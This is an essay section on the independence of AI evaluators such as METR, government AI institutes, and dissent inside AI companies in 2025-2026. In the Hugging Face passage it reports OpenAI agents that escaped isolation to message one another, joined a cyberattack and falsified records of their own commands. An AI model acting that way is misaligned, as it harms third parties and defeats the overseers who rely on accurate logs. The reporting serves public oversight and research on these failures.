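METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. According to METR, the team announced in September 2023 that it would become independent, and it took its present name that December. A week after the announcement, it published a description of responsible scaling policies, so it helped design the kind of policy it now reviews.

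METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, including the money that Anthropic's staff are about to give away. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

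The ban does not cover everyone with a stake in Anthropic. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. But METR has more than a dozen donors, so it probably depends much less on any one of them than Redwood Research did on Open Philanthropy.

AI companies also let METR use their models for free. In one investigation of OpenAI, METR used about $400,000 worth of credits. METR can't pay salaries with these credits, but without them it would have to raise more money or run fewer experiments.

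### Who can edit the reports

The terms have varied a good deal. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could decide which of its confidential evidence METR published, but none had editorial control.

Anthropic had more power over a later review of part of its August 2026 Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A veto is still a serious weakness, because the public might never learn that a vetoed review existed.

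Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced better terms in October, under which METR's team would get "employee-like access" and publish its results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices and used its equipment, though the company could still require some redactions. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial conditions, but its team depends on Anthropic operationally because it uses the company's data and equipment.

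### The November 2026 assessment of Anthropic

In its biggest investigation of Anthropic, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staffing.

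METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

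METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, and many people in AI safety would not want the material to spread either. But the redactions could also hide something embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell whether they do.

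METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a good reason to want a second opinion. Unlike the advice of the bioethics consultants whom Carl Elliott criticised, METR's conclusions can in principle be checked, but only by someone else to whom Anthropic gives access.

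METR also contradicted Anthropic. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the threshold in its safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

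METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR had criticized Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) wrote of the company's previous Risk Report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected that a staff survey Anthropic had used as evidence had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic gave METR more access afterward, which is the best evidence that an evaluator can contradict a company and keep its access.

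However, METR disputed Anthropic's description of its progress, not its decision to continue. The finding may not have hurt the company much. The Associated Press reported it two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), and some investors must have been pleased that the company was improving its models twice as fast.

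Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. METR may have influenced the announcement, but Anthropic had already warned on 2 November that it might soon meet the threshold. The order of publication doesn't show whether METR had any influence, because Anthropic had to read METR's findings before it could redact them.

### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's investigation of OpenAI shows the effect of dependence more clearly, because METR described that effect. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had found in the data.

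METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports findings unfavorable to OpenAI. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also researched how to tamper with the records of their own actions. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, they managed to make it look as if they had run a different command, though only on a small scale.

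OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, excluding earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of its own systems, its response to the attack and its plans to prevent another. It also let METR publish only 30 direct quotations from the models' written reasoning, while METR's private report had over 100.

METR acknowledged in a footnote that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies". Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this affected their "judgment calls" about drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. Grant recipients make similar adjustments to please donors but rarely admit this in writing.

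### The case against METR's independence

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some company staff. People also move between the companies and METR. Joe Benton, for example, left Anthropic for METR. SE Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be disqualified by a conflict of interest.

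METR's criticisms of Anthropic weaken the charge that METR can't be independent, but they don't answer the charge that it lacks authority. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal authority, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. In October 2025 METR acknowledged that its methods would not work against a company that was trying to game the review.

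OpenAI has also started to admit evaluators, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two others on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if the findings don't affect what companies decide to build.

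Better access would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity while working at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "auditing" because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If so, experts need to debate the evidence in public, and redactions do more harm here than in an ordinary audit.

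### The British and American institutes

Government institutes don't have to raise money from donors, but they have had the same problem with access. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and at a summit that month leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release. Neither institute had the legal power to make companies provide their models. Politico reported in April 2024 that several companies had not given the British institute the early access it expected.

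The institutes also recruited from the field they were examining. Christiano joined the American institute in 2024, and Geoffrey Irving, another researcher behind RLHF, joined the British one. They had expertise that few civil servants had, and long friendships with people at the companies.

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. In February the British one became the AI Security Institute, and ministers announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It kept testing whether models could help people with hacking or biological weapons, and that summer it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on controlling advanced AI. People worried about discrimination therefore lost more from the change than people worried about catastrophe.

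The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that regulations had been imposed under the guise of national security, and made the center industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing. This was a larger change of purpose, but the technical work continued. In September 2025 OpenAI credited the center with finding a way for attackers to take over its ChatGPT agent, a flaw the company then fixed.

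That month the center also published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The center did not need DeepSeek's permission, because it could download the models and run them on its own computers. The evaluation suited the administration's policy of competing with China, so it is poor evidence that the center would be as critical of an American company.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation toward its own interests. Research on capture in AI has focused more on policy in general than on these institutes. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, nine mentioned control of information, and seven the social status of people in the industry. Interviews can show what experts worry about, but not how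 often capture has happened. The concern about information clearly applies to the institutes, since companies know far more about their models than any official does. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and funding it independently. Britain has done both, but neither measure gives officials a right to see what happens inside a company.

### Why access is harder to replace than money

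Consumers Union could buy whatever it tested. METR can similarly buy access to a model that is on sale, but not to one that a company uses only internally. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model behind the attack was a prototype that the company never intended to release.

Refusing company money, as METR does, removes only part of an evaluator's dependence on the companies. An evaluator that loses a donor can look for another, but if Anthropic shuts METR out, nobody else can supply Anthropic's records. A company that grants access also gets power over the wording of a particular report, which most donors don't have.

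The companies also need METR to be credible. An outside review is worth little to them if everyone thinks they control the reviewer, so they have a reason to tolerate some criticism. METR also works with several companies, so it could lose one and carry on. A company's tolerance depends on how much it cares about its reputation, and would be weakest when it had something very damaging to hide.

### What legal powers would change

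An evaluator with a legal right of access would not need a company's invitation. After the Hugging Face attack, Common Dreams quoted two experts who said that, as far as they knew, only people with OpenAI's consent had examined the incident. They called for a federal body that could work with groups such as METR and compel documents and testimony. According to The Decoder's summary, METR says investigators need to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A public body could also choose its own questions, and METR would have less reason to worry that companies would stop inviting it after a harsh report.

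Trade secrets would still need protection, but an official could decide whether a redaction was justified. At present the company decides, even when the information could embarrass it.

Incident reporting, which California's SB 53 already requires of large developers, is a more modest remedy. It makes an incident harder to conceal, but the company can still control the explanation. According to IAPP, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack, but sending questions is a slow way to investigate more than a thousand very long transcripts.

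The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission request documents and evaluate general-purpose models itself. METR advises the EU's AI Office under a contract. California legislators have advanced SB 813, a bill on independent verification organisations, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. The commercial review boards in medicine suggest that if companies can choose and pay their verifiers under such schemes, they can look for a lenient one, even when the law requires a review.

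### Whether evaluators can impose a cost

METR does better on the opposition test than its dependence would suggest. It told the public that Anthropic had understated an important fact, and it described OpenAI's worst incident in detail. A captured evaluator would probably have done neither, and both companies kept working with METR.

But embarrassing a company hurts it much less than stopping it. A medical review board can block a trial, while METR can only publish its objections, with the company's redactions, and hope that somebody with more power acts on them. No known term of its agreements with Anthropic or OpenAI lets it delay a model. OpenAI made the costliest recent safety decision at either company, scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers found the model's faults.

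## Employee dissent and public campaigns, 2025 to 2026

In the second half of 2026, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI criticised their companies in public, several resigned, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. If a company had fully co-opted AI safety, its safety researchers might complain in meetings, but they wouldn't harm the company. Protest groups outside the companies were demanding that the work stop altogether.

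### Movements inside organisations

Mayer Zald and Michael Berger argued in *Social Movements in Organizations* (1978) that politics inside a company resembles politics inside a state. They described three kinds of revolt. In a coup, a few well-placed insiders replace the chief executive. In a bureaucratic insurgency, people in the middle of the organisation try to change a policy without replacing anyone. In a mass movement, large numbers of ordinary members act together, as in a strike.

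In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in what was close to a coup. Within a week, nearly all the staff had threatened to resign unless he came back, which is partly why the dismissal failed. Employees can therefore have great power over an AI company and use it to protect the chief executive.

Employees can also organise against a company policy. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* describes how workers at Google resisted the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI in warfare, and how Google then withdrew. The workers had made a specific demand, and Google gave up a contract to meet it.

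Most safety researchers are less confrontational. In 1995 Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully introduced the term "tempered radicals" for people committed both to their employer and to a cause that conflicts with how the employer operates. Such people usually aim for small wins. They risk learning to phrase objections in the company's language and putting off the harder ones until they have more influence, by which time they may no longer want to raise them. Allies outside the organisation help prevent this by keeping them in touch with the cause.

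If AI companies had absorbed their safety staff, we would expect the staff to lose touch with outsiders and object mainly to things that executives already had doubts about. Staff who still belonged to a movement would probably keep their outside allies and press demands that the company wanted to refuse.

### The July petition

*Pacing the Frontier*, a petition signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after news of the Hugging Face attack. It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

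ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) went further than the statement the employees signed, which asks only for the ability to slow down later. The signatories did not ask their own employers to do anything, and they did not promise to stop work if nothing happened.

The petition is also weak evidence of dissent because company leaders signed it, including Dario Amodei and four other founders of Anthropic, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that both companies endorsed the petition from their official accounts. Signing took more courage at Meta, where chief scientist Shengjia Zhao signed even though Mark Zuckerberg published a criticism of centralised AI regulation the same day.

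Huxiu contrasts the petition with the March 2023 call for a pause, which came mostly from people outside the leading companies and asked for an immediate stop. The petition's demand is much milder, as we would expect if the industry had co-opted the movement. But most of the people who signed it in 2026 had not asked for a pause in 2023, and many of them probably moved toward the movement's position.

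The term "pacing" came from Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to a letter she later wrote with two colleagues. Three weeks after the petition appeared, OpenAI used the word in the title of its announcement that it was slowing model development. On 1 October the company announced that it had dismissed Wang.

### Two departures from Anthropic

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton describes former colleagues who are terrified of the systems they are building but feel trapped, because less conscientious people may replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton thinks even holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win, but doubts that governments will act while outsiders can't see what is happening inside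 the companies. Benton went to METR to work on that problem.

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September attracted far more attention. Coxon, a capabilities researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote on X, "Neither company is acting responsibly". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he didn't claim it was fake. He also thought that private companies should not decide on their own whether to build this technology. He said he was leaving the industry. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala) reports that he left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares.

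Some of his colleagues publicly agreed with him but kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Few companies would be comfortable with a senior employee writing that, especially two months before selling shares to the public.

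Software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes Amodei's response to the warning: "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Within days Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown, warning that uncontrolled AI agents acting together might take over the internet, perhaps within six months (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*). paddo objects that Amodei planned to keep building.

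The opposition test is hard to apply here. A company that tolerates such criticism has not silenced its staff, but an employee who warns that AI might kill everyone isn't asking a chief executive who already believes this to change his mind. The real disagreement was over whether Anthropic should continue, and Coxon lost that argument.

He did have some effect in Washington. The Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders responded that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

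### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI was less tolerant. On 1 October it confirmed that it had dismissed Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times (*OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). The company told CBS News that they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The Wall Street Journal reported that they were accused of sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026).

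Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

The researchers set out their case in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of a leak to the press. They write that they worked within the norms of the time, and that if people can now be dismissed for conduct that was normal a month earlier, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They fear that former colleagues will hesitate to speak openly or work with outside experts.

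OpenAI responded on 9 October. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found violations of clear policies. OpenAI didn't say what the researchers had shared or which policy they had broken.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a strict rule, let people ignore it for years, and then enforce it against employees who have become a nuisance. To find out whether that happened here, an outsider would need to see the rule and know how OpenAI had treated other people who broke it. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling secrets, and safety researchers also worry about dangerous methods leaking.

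Outside oversight suffers whatever OpenAI's motive was, because METR relies on employees to explain the company's data, and those employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with outsiders. Meyerson and Scully thought such outside ties kept insiders from being absorbed. But in November OpenAI signed agreements to admit METR and Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to found. This suggests that OpenAI did not want to shut evaluators out, though it may want more control over who talks to them.

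### Robinson, Bengio and the case for leaving

David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October. He blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson thought this method "guarantees periodic failures", which get bigger as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

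OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). That doesn't really answer Robinson, who had complained that strengthening practices after each failure is the wrong method for a technology that needs as much care as a nuclear plant. He had helped run the process he was criticising, so his criticism is hard to attribute to an outsider's misunderstanding. There is no evidence that he left because of the dismissals.

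Five days later Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). In it he admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He accepts that employees of these companies have information and resources that others lack. But he thinks the companies' safety work does not slow the race enough, and that it sometimes gives way to the goal of making the next model easier to ship.

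Bengio can also offer researchers jobs at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he runs that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He therefore has an interest in persuading researchers to leave their companies, but he is also offering them somewhere else to do the work, which they would need if they left.

Bengio's advice has a serious drawback. OpenAI researchers found the faults that led the company to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra, and if the people most worried about safety had already left, it might have released the model. A single resignation is also unlikely to slow a company that can hire a replacement. Several hundred scarce researchers leaving together would be more likely to slow it, but Bengio addressed people as individuals and did not propose a strike.

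### What employees changed

Top AI researchers are hard to replace. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for them has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers.

The clearest concession came from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who cancelled plans to give another $25 million to Leading the Future after some researchers openly criticised it. Leading the Future is a network of political committees that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. It claims to have raised $140 million, so it could manage without the money, but the donation would have been large by the standards of AI safety campaigning.

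OpenAI's lobbying changed too. It supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California. Employees told Curi that they had helped push the company away from resisting regulation. The California decision is more striking because in 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits. But a company may give up very little by supporting a bill at the last minute, particularly if it expects the bill to pass anyway.

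OpenAI's spokesperson said instead that the company's positions depend on what it sees in its own technology and how quickly that technology is advancing. Other people close to the companies told Curi that executives were responding to the safety incidents and growing public hostility. On this view, the executives had decided some regulation was inevitable and wanted to shape it.

Meta is a rough comparison. It faced much the same political climate, and its chief scientist had signed the petition, but Zuckerberg still argued against centralised regulation. Public hostility alone therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI moved. Staff pressure might explain it, since 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition. But OpenAI, unlike Meta, had also just had to explain a cyberattack by its own models. We don't know what Brockman or Altman would have done if the researchers had kept quiet, so we can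 say only that employees probably made these decisions easier and perhaps earlier.

People in Washington thought the researchers had considerable influence. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a force in policy, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner. Researchers had also complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

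The threat to leave gives employees limited power. It is most effective when it comes from people who improve the models, and safety researchers often do other work. Most who leave can also join a rival, which hurts one company without slowing the industry. If AI systems take over more of the research, as both companies expect, the companies will need their researchers less.

### Subpoenas, protests and videos

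Groups outside the companies have no salaries to lose, but OpenAI put legal pressure on some of them. Elon Musk had sued the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and in 2025 OpenAI's lawyers used that case to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its plans to restructure. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the youth-led group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home in August, while Encode was lobbying for SB 53. OpenAI demanded his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees.

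Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. Asking whether Musk had paid them was reasonable, and Encode said he had not. It is less clear why a lawsuit about OpenAI's structure required messages about a state safety bill. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that he might be risking his career. A company has no need to subpoena groups it has co-opted, so the episode is evidence against co-optation. It also shows that opposing an AI company can be expensive for a nonprofit with a handful of staff.

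Street protest remained small. PauseAI organises legal demonstrations for a halt to the most advanced AI development, and Stop AI has been more confrontational. In 2025 activists in the Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He explained in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that he had decided a one-day protest was too easy to ignore. In March 2026 he organised a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The protesters wanted chief executives to commit to pausing if all the other companies did too.

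MIRI has taken its case directly to the public since it gave up technical research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and Soares toured with the book. The two met Sanders at MIRI's offices in February, and Soares spoke at the March protest.

Online videos reach far more people than any of these protests. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the videos on the British campaign group ControlAI's own channel had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A video the group paid an established YouTube creator to make had 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects. Views are a poor measure of political strength, though, because watching a video takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to voting differently.

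### The argument over a mass movement

Some people in AI safety think seeking mass support is a mistake. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (Leicht, 2025) argues that a mass movement needs a simple, stable demand, whereas useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. For example, a movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now have an unworkable demand, and its members might see any revision as a betrayal. A movement also needs visible progress. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and change tactics when the number stops falling, but nobody can see the risk of an AI catastrophe go down.

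Leicht expects other causes to take over as a result. Most people who dislike AI are worried about jobs, data centres or the power of technology companies, and they would soon outnumber those who joined because they feared extinction. He also worries that politicians will find the next wave of opposition easier to ignore if a few wealthy donors visibly organise it. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a bill, and Leicht thinks senators did so because they believed public opposition was genuine. He would prefer small groups with narrow causes, such as Encode.

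Some campaigners argue for a public movement on AI. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will pass AI laws one way or another, and that organised constituencies will decide what is in them. Surveys by the Seismic Foundation found that the public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, so a campaign about extinction alone has few potential members. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains AI risk to the public, wants campaigners to work first with parents and people who live near data centres, and then raise extinction.

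In a survey of 17 AI safety experts about the field's biggest mistakes, several named its insularity. One of them, Daniel Filan of METR, pointed to the industry's origins, remarking that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong." A movement that depends on experts with friends at the companies also needs supporters from outside those social circles.

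The earlier cases support the argument for a movement more than they support Leicht's argument. The climate campaigners of 2009 and the consumer lobbyists of 1978 had expertise and access, but lost partly because too few voters were organised behind them. But the history of recycling supports his warning about capture, since the activists' cause spread widely and lost its original purpose.

The evidence since he wrote is also mixed. Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Sanders have all endorsed a declaration on AI that calls for "Keeping Humans In Charge" and holding AI companies accountable. This unusually broad coalition has kept human control near the centre of its demands, but it has also kept those demands vague, and it might not survive an attempt to turn them into a specific law.

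### Looking for a radical flank effect

Haines measured the radical flank effect in the civil rights movement by tracking the income of moderate organisations. Nobody has done this for AI safety, so the evidence for the effect there comes mostly from the timing of events.

In March 2026, a tiny protest called for companies to agree to pause together. In July, more than a thousand employees asked for the means to do something similar, and in September both Altman and Amodei called for slower development. The protesters could claim some success, but the attack by OpenAI's models on another company, which became public a week before the employees' petition, explains the change much better.

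There are clearer signs of harm. On 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's forum over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack without reservation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", a label that industry-backed political committees apply to the whole field. Leicht had predicted this kind of guilt by association. He pointed out that radicals tend to help moderates only when the public can tell them apart, which is hard when the two groups share donors and vocabulary.

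Moderates have tried to keep their distance. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him to lead its public outreach, when recordings surfaced in which he talked about burning down AI companies' offices. He said he regretted the wording. However, moderate groups don't seem to have lost their access after the attack, since METR's biggest investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic both came later.

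A helpful flank effect is more plausible inside the companies. Coxon's resignation prompted Hubinger to say publicly that Anthropic had no plan, and Benton to explain an earlier, quieter departure. An employee who only wanted more transparency looked moderate next to someone who had quit the industry. But these people already held their views, so Coxon may have influenced the timing of their statements more than their aims.

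### The result of the opposition test

The evidence on this test counts against full co-optation. Employees criticised their companies in language that an ordinary business would not tolerate, and outside groups campaigned to shut down the companies' main projects. OpenAI's subpoenas and dismissals suggest that it saw at least some of these people as a problem.

Employee dissent and public campaigns had modest effects on the companies. Brockman kept $25 million that he had meant to spend on politics, and OpenAI backed two state bills. OpenAI and Anthropic both received some very bad publicity, but Anthropic still sold shares to the public two months after Coxon resigned. No protest or resignation is known to have delayed a model. The researchers who got GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled used OpenAI's own procedures and presented evidence about that particular product.

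The demands also differ depending on who makes them. MIRI and PauseAI, which do not depend on the companies for money or access, want them to stop. In their petition, the employees ask a government to develop tools for slowing down later, and Benton would settle for holding the present pace. MIRI has become more radical after more than twenty years, which suggests that acquiring staff and offices is not enough to make an organisation moderate. This supports the view that closeness to the companies softens people's demands. However, selection may explain some of the difference, because somebody who wants Anthropic to shut down is unlikely to apply for a job there.
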